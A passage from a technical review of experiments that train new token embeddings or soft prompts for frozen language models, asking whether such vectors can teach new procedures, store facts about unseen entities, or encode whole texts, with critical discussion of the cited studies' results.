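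These failures differ from the one in the digit task, where the longer words still worked on the problems they were trained for and lost only their ability to combine with other operations. Someone tuning the length only on familiar problems would therefore have no reason to stop at 20. Even a new skill as simple as rotating a few digits needed several vectors for near-perfect accuracy.

### Writing with two kinds of argument

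The digit task is artificial, so Berthon and colleagues also used Skill-Mix, a benchmark in which a model writes a short text on a given topic that demonstrates several named skills. They chose two skills at which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did poorly. One was modus ponens, an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The other was the statistical syllogism, which applies something true of most cases to a particular case, as in "almost all people are taller than 26 inches, so Gareth is too".

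For each skill, GPT-5 wrote 300 training answers, 100 each for texts with one, two and three skills. The two target skills never appeared together in training. Each target skill got 20 vectors, which replaced its name wherever it occurred in the prompt. The test had 50 requests for texts showing both skills, and GPT-5 graded the results.

Whether trained with LoRA, prompt tuning or a new token, each model did well on the skill it was trained on but not on the other one. Using both new tokens together gave high accuracy on both skills. Combining tokens this way is useful in practice, but the comparison favors them, because the two tokens were trained on 600 examples in total and each LoRA model on only 300. A LoRA model trained on both sets would have been a fairer comparison.

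It is also doubtful that Llama learned a procedure here. Every prompt contained a definition and an example of each skill, and a model of this size has surely been trained on many arguments of both kinds. It more likely had trouble making them recognisable within a few lines. Since GPT-5 both wrote the training answers and graded the test, the vectors may partly encode the style of argument that GPT-5 tends to write and rate highly.

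### How new were the new operations?

INV-POL is the opposite of a known operation, POL, but it also gives the same answer as two known operations in a row, "[ADD][POL]", for every string. This is because adding 1 to a digit turns odd into even and even into odd. For example, ADD turns 472 into 583, and POL turns 583 into 101. The model had been trained on "[ADD][POL]" before it was frozen.

The twenty vectors in INV-POL have more than enough capacity to imitate the text "[ADD][POL]", so the token may be an abbreviation for something the user could already have written. Nobody has checked whether it is, but the possibility makes INV-POL poor evidence that a new token can teach a new procedure.

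SHIFT is better evidence because no sequence of known operations can rotate a string of three or more different digits. ADD, SUB and POL don't move digits, REV can only reverse the string, and sorting discards the original order. Yet the frozen model learned SHIFT almost perfectly in familiar combinations, from vectors alone.

But SHIFT may not have been new to the model either. Moving each digit one place later is close to plain copying, and REV also takes digits from other places. Qwen2.5-0.5B had also been pretrained on a great deal of text and code before it was trained on the seven operations, and programs that rotate lists are common. The experimenters controlled only the training in their own format, so the model could have learned to rotate lists earlier.

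### What a harder test would need

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a large model. A harder test would therefore start with a model trained from scratch on a known list of operations. No short sequence of those operations should reproduce the new one, which is easy to check because seven operations in up to three steps give only 399 sequences. The scoring should exclude problems the model can solve by ignoring one of the operations.

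In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) tested a design close to this one. They trained a small transformer on four operations: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 and adding 2. They then froze it and trained a prefix of 12 positions with separate vectors at every layer, which gives more control than vectors at the input alone. Prefix-tuning taught the model to sort and then add 1 with 93% accuracy, although its original training had never combined the two. It reached only 1% accuracy on the "double histogram", which replaces each number with the count of its occurrences, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

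Counting equal numbers is not hard for a transformer. In a smaller version of the model, LoRA learned the double histogram with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters again made no progress. So the prefix didn't fail because it had too few parameters. A similar comparison for a new token would show whether the frozen layers can't do the task or too few parameters were trained. These were toy models, however, and a large model has far more operations to recombine.

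Even if the SHIFT experiment succeeded, it would need to be repeated on untrained layers to show how much the model's earlier learning contributes. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the tables around them, including the vectors that mark position. With 1,024 numbers per vector, these models added ten-digit numbers without error, so some computations are available in a transformer before its layers are trained. However, training whole tables gives much more freedom than adding one word.

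In *Reasoning with Neologisms*, a follow-up on string manipulation, Berthon and van der Schaar measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a new token only made the model choose answers it already produced occasionally, the original model should do as well given enough attempts. They conclude from this measure that the tokens add new skills.

The measure can rule out that the token only makes the model's existing answers more likely, but it is less able to rule out that the token recombines skills the model already had. The original model might fail every attempt when given an unknown label for INV-POL and still solve "[ADD][POL]" easily. The follow-up also reports that fine-tuning combined skills better than the tokens did in small models, and that this gap shrinks as models grow. But LoRA was the worst of the three methods at combining skills in the digit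 task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the task and the training.

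## Can a new token carry facts about an entity the model has never met?

Arbitrary facts are a stricter test of what a vector can add to a frozen model than new procedures are. The model may be able to assemble a new procedure from operations it has already learned, but it can't work out the height of a tower that never appeared in its training data.

Researchers have inserted vectors for entities (named things, such as people and places) into frozen models since at least 2019. In most of these experiments, though, the entities had probably appeared in the model's training data.

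### Entity vectors from Wikipedia

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) took entity vectors from a separate program, Wikipedia2Vec, and gave them to BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in text. Wikipedia2Vec learns vectors for words and Wikipedia articles in one shared space, based on which words and links occur together. It has one vector for the word "French" and another for the French actor Jean Marais. BERT has its own embedding for "French" but none for Marais, whose name it reads in pieces.

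Words that appear in both vocabularies make it possible to translate between the two sets of vectors. With $a_x$ for the Wikipedia2Vec vector of a word $x$ and $e_x$ for its input embedding in BERT, Poerner and colleagues looked for the matrix $W$ that brings the two closest together across all shared words:

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W} \sum_{x} \lVert W a_x - e_x \rVert_2^2.$$

They then multiplied the vectors of 2.7 million articles by this matrix and placed the results in BERT's input like ordinary embeddings. Neither BERT nor the new vectors were trained further.

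The test was LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". BERT often seemed to infer the answer from the name, predicting "French" for Marais but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Poerner and colleagues therefore made a harder version, LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"), by removing questions whose answer is part of the name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla, and questions whose answer BERT associates with the person's first or last name.

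The table gives the percentage of questions that the smaller version of BERT answered correctly, averaged over types of fact. ERNIE and KnowBert are versions of BERT that were given extra layers for entity vectors and trained further.

| What the model reads | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 29.2 | 20.2 |
| Entity vector only | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Entity vector and name | 36.2 | 31.1 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 | 24.7 |
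| KnowBert | 31.7 | 24.6 |

On LAMA, the vector alone did no better than the name alone, but on LAMA-UHN it scored 8 points higher. So the vector gave BERT information that it couldn't get from the name. Using the vector and name together worked best on both tests, although the name could still mislead BERT. For Sylvia Lopez, another French-speaking actor, BERT answered "French" from the vector alone and "Spanish" when it also had the name.

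BERT's training text included English Wikipedia, so it already covered most of these entities. The vector may have helped BERT retrieve facts that it had stored but couldn't retrieve from the name. The vector may also have contained some of the answers. Wikipedia2Vec trains an article's vector to predict related words, so the vector for Marais probably lies near the one for "French", and the linear map would roughly preserve this closeness. BERT would then only need to pick the language that best matches the input vector. The LAMA scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

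*Entity-aware Transformers for Entity Search* (Gerritse, Hasibi and de Vries, 2022) used the same vectors in a search engine built on BERT. The vectors helped most with names that BERT splits into several subtokens, such as "Tuvalu". These names tend to belong to less popular entities. But this model was not frozen, so its layers could learn to use the vectors.

### Entity vectors from the model's own predictions

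E-BERT needs a second program that has already learned about the entity. *A Simple but Effective Pluggable Entity Lookup Table for Pre-trained Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces PELT, which builds the vector from the language model's own outputs. PELT collects up to 256 sentences that mention the entity, replaces the entity with a blank, and records the model's final state $h_i$ at each blank.

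Suppose the entity had its own output embedding $e$. The loss for predicting it at all these blanks would be

$$\mathcal{L}(e) = \sum_i \log Z_i - e \cdot \sum_i h_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is the sum that turns scores into probabilities. One new entity changes $Z_i$ very little, so Ye and colleagues ignore that term. For a vector of fixed length, the loss is then lowest when $e$ points in the same direction as the sum of the final states:

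$$e = C \sum_i h_i,$$

with $C$ chosen to give all entity vectors the same length. This amounts to the update rule for output embeddings without the part that pushes the vector away from places where the word doesn't belong. BERT uses one table for input and output, so the result can also serve as an input embedding. PELT inserts it in brackets after the entity's name.

On T-REx, the larger part of LAMA, this raised BERT's score from 34.9% to 40.7%, and from 26.8% to 34.5% without the helpful names. On Google-RE, the other part, which asks for details such as a person's birthplace, the score fell from 13.9% to 13.3%. A sum over many sentences preserves what they have in common, but a birthplace may occur in only one or two.

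The gains were largest for rare entities. RoBERTa's score on T-REx rose from 18.1% to 21.9% for entities with fewer than ten mentions in Wikipedia, and from 26.1% to 28.7% for those with at least 100. But Wikipedia was part of RoBERTa's training text, so even the rare entities were probably not new to the model.

One of Ye and colleagues' examples does involve a new entity, COVID-19. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so it can't have been trained on text about the disease. With a vector for COVID-19, the model should complete "Most people with COVID-19 have a dry ___ they can feel in their chest" with "cough". However, this example only illustrates the method, and most readers could fill that blank without knowing the disease.

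The best evidence on unfamiliar entities comes from a biomedical test in which the model saw one example of each of ten relations and had to choose which one held between two entities. PELT raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. However, Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on other relations, so it wasn't frozen. A vector could also help just by indicating that one entity is a drug and the other a disease.

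### Facts that a frozen model can't get at

*Knowledge Prompts* (dos Santos, Dong and colleagues at Google, 2022) trained a soft prompt for each of 1.1 million entities to store facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, while keeping Google's T5 model frozen. T5 had to fill in blanks such as "Germany capital ___", and its errors were used to update only Germany's soft prompt. The reversed version, "___ capital Berlin", updated only Berlin's.

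They then asked T5 ordinary questions about these entities, adding to each question the soft prompt of the entity in it. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for three sizes of T5. The soft prompts stayed the same when T5 was fine-tuned on questions.

| Parameters in T5 | Frozen, no soft prompts | Frozen, soft prompts | Fine-tuned, no soft prompts | Fine-tuned, soft prompts |
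|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.1 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 54.1 |
| 220 million | 0.0 | 8.8 | 35.1 | 58.9 |
| 770 million | 0.0 | 8.8 | 36.6 | 58.3 |

For the middle size, the soft prompts added 9 points when the model was frozen and 24 points when it had been fine-tuned. They evidently contained many facts that frozen T5 could not use to answer questions, partly because it could hardly answer questions at all. It had learned to use the soft prompts only through the short format with blanks, and success in that format carried over poorly to ordinary English.

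The soft prompts also grouped entities by type. For Fairmont station, a streetcar stop in Salt Lake City, the most similar soft prompts all belonged to other streetcar stops in the same city. This similarity helps a model identify an entity's type, but not facts that can differ between entities of that type, such as the opening dates of two stops on the same line.

### Learning a concept from its definitions

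*Concept Tokens*, by Ignacio Sastre and Aiala Rosá, comes closer to teaching a model a new word by explaining it. The method takes several passages that define a concept, replaces every mention of the concept with a new token, and trains that token's input embedding on next-token prediction. The passages contain no examples of the task the token will later be used for.

The idea came from the same team's *Memory Tokens* (2025), which trained one vector to make a frozen model reproduce an entire text word for word. When the vector is trained on several definitions instead, no single text is the right continuation, and Sastre and Rosá hope the best compromise is a vector that represents the concept itself. All their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight.

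Their first concept was hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods. GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs about it that used the word 102 times. Sastre and Rosá then put the trained token in Llama's instructions and asked it 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining several facts. Llama had no documents to consult. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers and agreed well with human raters on a sample of 100. The table gives percentages.

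| Instruction to Llama | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond being helpful | 25.1 | 28.7 | 46.2 |
| "Do not generate" + new token | 17.6 | 21.9 | 60.5 |
| "Generate" + new token | 16.5 | 31.2 | 52.3 |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5 | 19.1 | 65.4 |
| The same, with all the definitions | 17.5 | 21.6 | 60.9 |

The negated token made Llama answer less often but no more accurately, removing 68 hallucinated answers and 75 correct ones. Sastre and Rosá suggest that Llama can't predict which of its answers will be wrong. That would explain why even the full definitions didn't help it choose which ones to withhold.

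When the prompt used the token to ask for hallucinations, the model produced only 25 more of them, which may be due to chance, and 86 fewer correct answers. The odd instruction alone may have caused some of this damage. Testing an unrelated token in the same sentence would have shown how much, but none of the five conditions included one.

Llama already had a word for this concept, and that word reduced hallucinations slightly more than the token did. The experiment shows that a vector trained on definitions can affect behaviour, but not that it can introduce a new concept.

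### A technique that the English word didn't convey

The second concept was recasting, a language-teaching technique. If a pupil says "she like reading", the teacher replies "She likes reading" and continues the conversation without pointing out the mistake. GPT-5 wrote eight definitions, with 64 mentions of the word. Llama then played the teacher in 306 short exchanges based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren. The pupil's answer contained a mistake in 215 of these exchanges.

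The table gives the percentage of Llama's replies of each kind, as judged by people.

| Instruction to Llama | Pupil made a mistake: recast | Pupil made a mistake: explicit correction | Pupil made no mistake: any correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | 23.3 | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Correct mistakes with the new token's technique | 62.3 | 26.0 | 53.8 |
| Don't correct mistakes with that technique | 20.5 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
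| Correct mistakes with "recasting" | 16.7 | 78.1 | 70.3 |
| The same, with all the definitions | 94.0 | 5.6 | 90.1 |

The most informative comparison is between the token and the word "recasting", because the rest of the instruction was the same. The word mostly led to explicit corrections, while the token led to recasts in 62% of cases. The vector therefore contained some of the information in the definitions, in a form Llama could use.

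The vector didn't convey all of the technique. With the definitions in the prompt, Llama recast 94% of the mistakes, so its frozen layers could carry out the technique much more consistently than they did with the token. But the definitions also led Llama to "correct" nine out of ten answers that had no mistakes. When a pupil correctly wrote "she's 14 years old", Llama replied "She's fourteen years old". With the token, it asked whether the girl was in high school. Llama also asked a follow-up question in 98% of its replies with the token, compared with 63% with the definitions.

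If a reply counts as right when it recasts a mistake or leaves a correct answer alone, Llama was right 58% of the time with the token, 69% with the definitions and 44% with neither.

Sastre and Rosá also report that negating the token suppresses recasting, but the evidence is weak. Recasts fell only from 50 to 44, while explicit corrections fell from 51 to 17. The instruction not to correct mistakes could explain most of these decreases, whatever the token meant.

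### The Eiffel Tower and the Austral Tower

Neither experiment required the vector to hold a particular name or number. To test whether a vector could, Sastre and Rosá trained tokens for two towers. They trained one on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower. They trained the other on a 35-page Wikipedia-style article, written by Claude 4 Sonnet, about the Austral Tower, an invented steel-and-glass landmark in Montevideo that supposedly opened in 1925.

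They cut each article into chunks with exactly one mention of the tower, replaced that mention with the new token, and trained the vector on all the chunks three times. In the invented article, they put "(Austral Tower)" after the token so that Llama could learn the name. They then tested each token with ten prompts.

| Prompt, with the token in place of "it" | Eiffel Tower token | Austral Tower token |
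|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | Correct | Invents a builder with a plausible Uruguayan name |
| Where is it located? | Correct | Correct, but adds invented details |
| Tell me everything you know about it | Good summary of the key facts | Right general picture, with details such as height, date and architect made up |
| Summarize it in one line | Correct | Right general picture, wrong height |
| Make a joke about it | Joke about the tower's "angle" | Almost the same joke |
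| If I were it, what could you be to compete with me? | Famous landmarks | A newly invented tower |
| It is particularly attractive because… | Accurate reasons | Reasons that fit the article |
| Between it and another landmark, I would rather visit the one located in… | Paris | New York |
| Its city is related to it as New York is related to… | The Statue of Liberty | The Statue of Liberty |
| Its material is to it what stone is to… | A cathedral | A cathedral |

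The Eiffel Tower token performed well throughout, but Llama's frozen weights already held facts about the tower. Almost every chunk of the article is easier to predict with a vector that Llama processes like the name "Eiffel Tower", so training only had to find such a vector. The frozen layers could then supply the architect and the city.

No such meaning existed for the Austral Tower token. It made Llama describe a large, culturally important tower associated with Montevideo, and Llama guessed the rest. Even the location was uncertain. In the prompt about which landmark to visit, the alternative was the Eiffel Tower, so New York was wrong for both landmarks, and Llama gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo.

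The two analogies are weak evidence about either token. The prompts named the city and the material, and "the Statue of Liberty" would be a sensible answer for almost any landmark. Llama could also have inferred from the name that the Austral Tower is a tower somewhere in the south, but not that it is in Montevideo, so at least that fact seems to have come from training.

Sastre and Rosá conclude that a concept token conveys a general theme but doesn't reliably store new details. This fits their results, but they tested only one model, with one vector per tower and ten handmade prompts, and they didn't score the answers. They also didn't try the same prompts with the article included, or with the ordinary words "Austral Tower" in place of the token, which would have shown how much Llama guesses from the name.

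The failure also doesn't show that one vector can't hold the details. A general idea of a Montevideo landmark helps predict text in nearly every chunk, whereas the builder's name helps only where it occurs. Three passes through the article may have been enough to learn the general idea but not the name. The hallucination token had 400 passes through a much shorter text. Longer training might have stored more details, though *Knowledge Prompts* suggests that a frozen model may still be unable to use them to answer ordinary questions.

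### Measuring whether new facts get in

*ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) is the closest thing to a large-scale test of single vectors. A separate network converts an entity's Wikidata entries, such as Albert Einstein's "walrus moustache", into one or more vectors that go into the prompt after the entity's name, so no vector has to be trained for each entity. The network learned to produce vectors that let a frozen GPT-2 predict the ends of sentences about other entities.

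Barmettler and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of sentences about new entities that the model completed correctly with its top prediction.

| What GPT-2 reads besides the sentence | Artificial sentences | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Wikidata facts as text | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| One vector | 10.0 | 33.3 |
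| Fifteen vectors | 16.2 | 46.7 |

These are large improvements for a frozen model, but the entities were new only to the network that makes the vectors. Many of them may well have appeared in GPT-2's training data, as they had in BERT's. GPT-2 also did much worse when Barmettler and colleagues tested it on a set of ordinary questions. It answered 7.6% correctly with ten vectors and none without them. All the facts were one step away from the entity in Wikidata, so the results don't show how well the method handles questions that combine several facts.

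Some of the improvement might not come from facts. The network trained on millions of similar sentences, so its vectors could also make GPT-2 more likely to give the kind of answer these sentences usually end with. A single vector used for every entity could do that too.

G-Retriever, a related method, converts a network of facts into a single vector for a frozen Llama-2, which also receives the facts as text. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that these vectors were almost identical for different inputs, with cosine similarities above 0.98. A trained constant vector with no access to the facts did as well as G-Retriever or slightly better on all three benchmarks, scoring 71.3% against 70.3% on one of them. Yet setting G-Retriever's vector to zero lowered scores by 60 to 82 points, so the model depended on the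 vector even though it carried almost no information about the particular facts.

ConceptFormer is less likely to have this problem, because its vectors are the only source of the facts. G-Retriever's text input also contained the facts, so its vector didn't have to. But only a comparison with a constant vector would show how much of ConceptFormer's improvement depends on the facts.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a single input embedding on new facts and then measure how well a frozen model answers paraphrased, reversed and multi-step questions about them. *User as Engram* (2026) includes a small paraphrase test, but it stores facts in a memory table that the model looks up by short sequences of words. After learning four facts in one phrasing each, the model answered 10 of 20 paraphrased questions correctly, mostly those that ended with the same words as the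 original. When the researchers stored all five phrasings of each fact, the model answered every question correctly.

The Austral Tower's input embedding can't help the model answer a reversed question such as "Which tower opened in Montevideo in 1925?", because the question doesn't contain the tower's token. The soft prompts for Germany and Berlin avoid this problem by storing the same fact in both. For an invented tower, the experimenters would have to list the token among the possible answers or train an output embedding as well.

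Multi-step questions would show whether the model can build on a fact from the vector. If the invented article said that a real engineer built the tower, one could ask where the tower's builder was born. Llama would have to get the engineer's name from the vector and the birthplace from its own layers. This is possible in principle, since Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a toy transformer whose frozen feed-forward layer could read new facts from new embeddings.

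The test would also need several invented towers with different builders, heights and dates. Experimenters could then swap two towers' vectors without changing the question. If the answers switched, the facts would have to come from the vectors.

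## How much information fits in one vector, and how much of it can the model use?

Llama may have made up the Austral Tower's height because the tower's vector had no room for it, or because the vector held the height in a form that the model couldn't use. Researchers have measured how much a single vector can hold by training one to make a frozen model write out a whole text. One such vector can make the model write more than a thousand tokens, but it seems to be of little use for anything else.

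### An upper bound

Suppose a vector has $d$ numbers, each stored in $b$ bits. There are then at most $2^{db}$ different vectors. A frozen model that always writes its most probable next token turns each of them into one fixed text. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, there are $|V|^L$ possible texts of $L$ tokens. If each of these texts is to have a vector of its own, then

$$|V|^{L} \le 2^{db}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |V|}.$$

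Each vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each is 32,768 bits. Picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$ bits, so one vector can encode at most about 1,931 arbitrary tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has vectors twice as long, so its limit is about 3,862.

This bound applies to arbitrary strings of tokens. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so a vector has to supply far fewer than 17 bits per token. If the model has memorized a text, the vector may need to supply only enough information to identify it.

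### One vector for a whole text

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this capacity real models can use. They placed one trainable vector in front of a text and trained it to make the frozen model predict that text. This is embedding-only tuning with a single training example. Each text had its own vector, which started from random values and was trained for up to 5,000 steps. For the larger models and longer texts, this took 10 to 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

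The prose came from PG-19, a collection of old books, with 50 passages for each length tested. The random texts were strings of words drawn from a list of 100,000. Kuratov and colleagues counted a length as reached if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. They used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Tokens of prose | Tokens of random words |
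|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 384 | 249 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 |

The models had probably seen many of the PG-19 books in training, but Llama-3.1-8B also reached 1,568 tokens on fan fiction published after its release, so prior exposure doesn't explain the result. The length reached depends a lot on the network that reads the vector, and not only on the vector's size, since three of these models use vectors of 2,048 numbers and reach very different lengths.

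A model can reproduce more text from several vectors than from one. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, somewhat less than 16 times its limit for a single vector. The vectors take up fewer positions in the model's input than the text would, but they don't save disk space. A single vector for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8 kilobytes, which is more than the text it reproduces.

*Memory Tokens* independently reported the same effect in the same year. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 of its main test passages, which were in English and Spanish, and the longer ones averaged over 200 tokens. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced only one of the 20 passages of about 213 tokens, although Kuratov and colleagues got 512 tokens from the same model. The two teams trained their vectors with different settings, so failing to find a suitable vector is weak evidence that none exists.

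### Why surprise matters more than length

From one trained vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce about twice as much prose as random text, but the two texts had similar total cross-entropy. Total cross-entropy measures how unpredictable a text is for the model. It is the sum of $-\log p$ over all the text's tokens, using the probabilities the model gives without the trained vector. Kuratov and colleagues found that each model could reproduce texts whose cross-entropy was below a certain cutoff. For texts above the cutoff, the vector still lowered the cross-entropy by a roughly constant amount, which they call the information gain.

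For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain was similar for all three kinds of text, at 4,866 for the books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. A vector still holds fewer random words than words of a novel, because the frozen model can predict much of a novel without help, while the vector has to supply nearly all of a random sequence. The gain varied more for the Pythia models, whose vectors gained up to 46% more on random words than on prose.

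The paper gives these gains in bits, but the figures for random words only make sense in nats, the natural-logarithm unit equal to about 1.44 bits. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) used the same kind of random text, and its results put the cross-entropy at about 6.1 nats (8.7 bits) per token for the smaller Llama models. At that rate, the 792 tokens that Llama-3.1-8B reproduced contain about 4,800 nats, or 6,900 bits. Reproducing them with 99% accuracy requires removing nearly all of that uncertainty, which a gain of 4,541 nats would do, whereas a gain of 4,541 bits would leave a third of it.

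A gain of 4,866 nats is about 7,000 bits, or 11% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. On a poster about the work, Kuratov and colleagues say that today's models use 10 to 30% of the theoretical capacity, but they count correctly predicted tokens, which treats every token of prose as if it contained the full 17 bits. Measured by information, the Llama models use about a tenth.

Kuratov and colleagues conclude that a model with more parameters makes better use of the same vector, because the 8B model stored more than the 3B one and they list both with vectors of 4,096 numbers. But the vectors of Llama-3.2-3B have only 3,072 numbers, as *Memory Tokens* states. With that figure, and with the gains taken to be in nats, all three Llama models store about 1.6 bits of random text per number in the vector. Such close agreement is probably partly chance, since the gains vary by about 20% between texts,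 but there is no sign that the larger model uses each number better.

Some of the capacity goes unused because many different vectors produce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues trained vectors for one passage from different random starting points, the vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different passages.

### The last one per cent

An accuracy of 99% still allows 15 errors in a text of 1,568 tokens. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and then had the models generate text freely from the vector. Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly under teacher forcing, but only 0.4% in free generation.

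Nearly all of the gap between teacher forcing and free generation comes from where the errors are. In every one of the 50 texts, Llama-3.1-8B got the first two tokens wrong. Under teacher forcing, this counts as two errors, because the test replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model continues. In free generation, the model has to continue from its own mistake, and the vector was never trained for a text that starts differently. The start is probably the hardest part because the model has only the vector to go by, whereas for later tokens it also has the preceding text. Tripling the weight of the first two tokens in training helped with the first but not the second, and free generation still failed.

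Even a single wrong token can spoil the rest of the text during free generation. In another run, accuracy under teacher forcing averaged 99.96%, or less than one wrong token per text, but free generation recovered only 40% of the tokens. The scores varied so widely that the model must have reproduced most texts either almost completely or hardly at all.

Tarasov and colleagues avoid these errors by lengthening the target text one token at a time. They train the vector until the model predicts the first token, then continue from that vector until it predicts the first two, and so on. They stop when a new token takes more than 1,000 steps or the whole text takes more than 10,000. If the model predicts every token correctly given the correct earlier ones, it should also reproduce the text when generating freely, because each correct prediction gives the next one correct text to continue from.

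With this procedure, Llama-3.1-8B recovered an average of 1,438 tokens of PG-19 prose. An earlier run on 10 texts gave 1,064, so the average depends a good deal on the sample. It also reflects the limit on training as much as the vector's capacity, because Llama's runs typically used nearly all of their 10,000 steps. A variant that searches for the vector in a smaller space reached 1,697 tokens.

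The paper reports this recovery as perfect in its main results, including in free generation, but its appendix reports that Llama-3.1-8B recovered only 68.5% of the tokens with ordinary generation software. Training stops once the correct token scores slightly higher than the runner-up. The software adds the same numbers in a different order depending on the length of the text so far, and the resulting rounding differences are enough to reverse a near-tie. After one wrong token, the rest of the output goes wrong too.

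Generating with the same calculation as in training recovers most of the lost tokens. The other remedy is to train until every correct token scores clearly higher than the alternatives. With a strict version of this remedy, ordinary generation reproduced the texts perfectly, but they averaged only 700 tokens. So a vector can hold 1,438 tokens under controlled conditions, but about half as many if it has to work in everyday software.

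With this method, tokens that were more surprising to the model tended to take more training steps, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was positive in every text and in all four models tested. This supports the view that how much of a vector's capacity a text uses depends on how surprising the text is to the model, not on its length.

### Can the model use what it can recite?

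If a passage's vector gives the model the passage's content, the model should be able to use the vector to answer questions. At the least, adding the vector when the model already has the passage shouldn't make its answers worse. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a short description, and ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions. For each item, they trained a vector to reproduce the text that comes before the answer, then placed the vector in front of that same text. The option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer, so the model didn't have to write anything.

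The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25.

| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0 | 37.6 | 53.1 | 49.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6 | 37.0 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 40.8 | 63.5 | 43.3 |

The text contained everything the model needed, but the vector made the model perform worse. A likely cause is that training puts no constraint on anything after the last token of the text, so a vector can distort the model's judgement of possible answers by any amount without raising the loss. Failed recitation doesn't explain the drop, because the scores with the vector include only items whose text the model could reproduce perfectly.

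The vector was even less useful without the text. With only the vector, SmolLM2-1.7B scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, 30.9% on ARC-Easy and 22.9% on ARC-Challenge. With only the text, it scored 53.3%, 53.9% and 40.3% when only the answers' own probabilities counted. Some HellaSwag endings may be more plausible than others even without the description, so the model may have scored 34.6% without getting anything from the vector. Testing it with neither text nor vector would show whether the vector helped.

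Results were worst when the model had to write its answer. On MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B normally scored 63.2%. Replacing only the examples with the vector lowered the score to 48.1%. When the vector replaced both the examples and the question, Llama, SmolLM2 and Gemma-3-4B gave no valid answers. A random vector in the same place lowered Llama's score by only half a percentage point, so an unfamiliar vector is not enough to cause such a failure.

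This collapse is less informative than it looks, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the question's text still followed the vector in the worst condition. If it didn't, Llama may have started reciting the exam, as the vector was trained to make it do. The random vector would then be a poor comparison, because Llama scored 62.7% with it and could hardly have done so without reading the questions. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of harm.

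### Where the harm enters

Attention seemed a likely cause, because in some layers between 20% and 60% of all attention goes to the vector, which might leave too little for the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with attention knockout, in which they stopped the other positions from attending to the vector at chosen layers without altering the rest of the calculation. They then measured how well Llama-3.1-8B recited the text and how well it did on HellaSwag.

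Attention to the vector is highest in the late layers, but blocking any one of them had almost no effect. Blocking one of the earliest layers badly damaged recitation and, if anything, slightly improved the HellaSwag score.

They also blocked layers cumulatively, from the bottom up and from the top down. Blocking the first several of the 32 layers was enough to return HellaSwag to its normal level, but recitation broke down. When they blocked from the top down, the HellaSwag score stayed low until they reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same pattern.

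So the vector both helps and harms the model mainly through the early layers. By the time the late layers attend to it, it has already influenced the text positions, and blocking attention to it there is too late to remove that influence. A model also assembles words from their pieces in the early layers, so a vector that overrides those layers might disrupt how the model reads everything that follows. The knockout experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it shows that heavy attention to a vector doesn't reliably indicate a large effect.

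### Deeper and wider models

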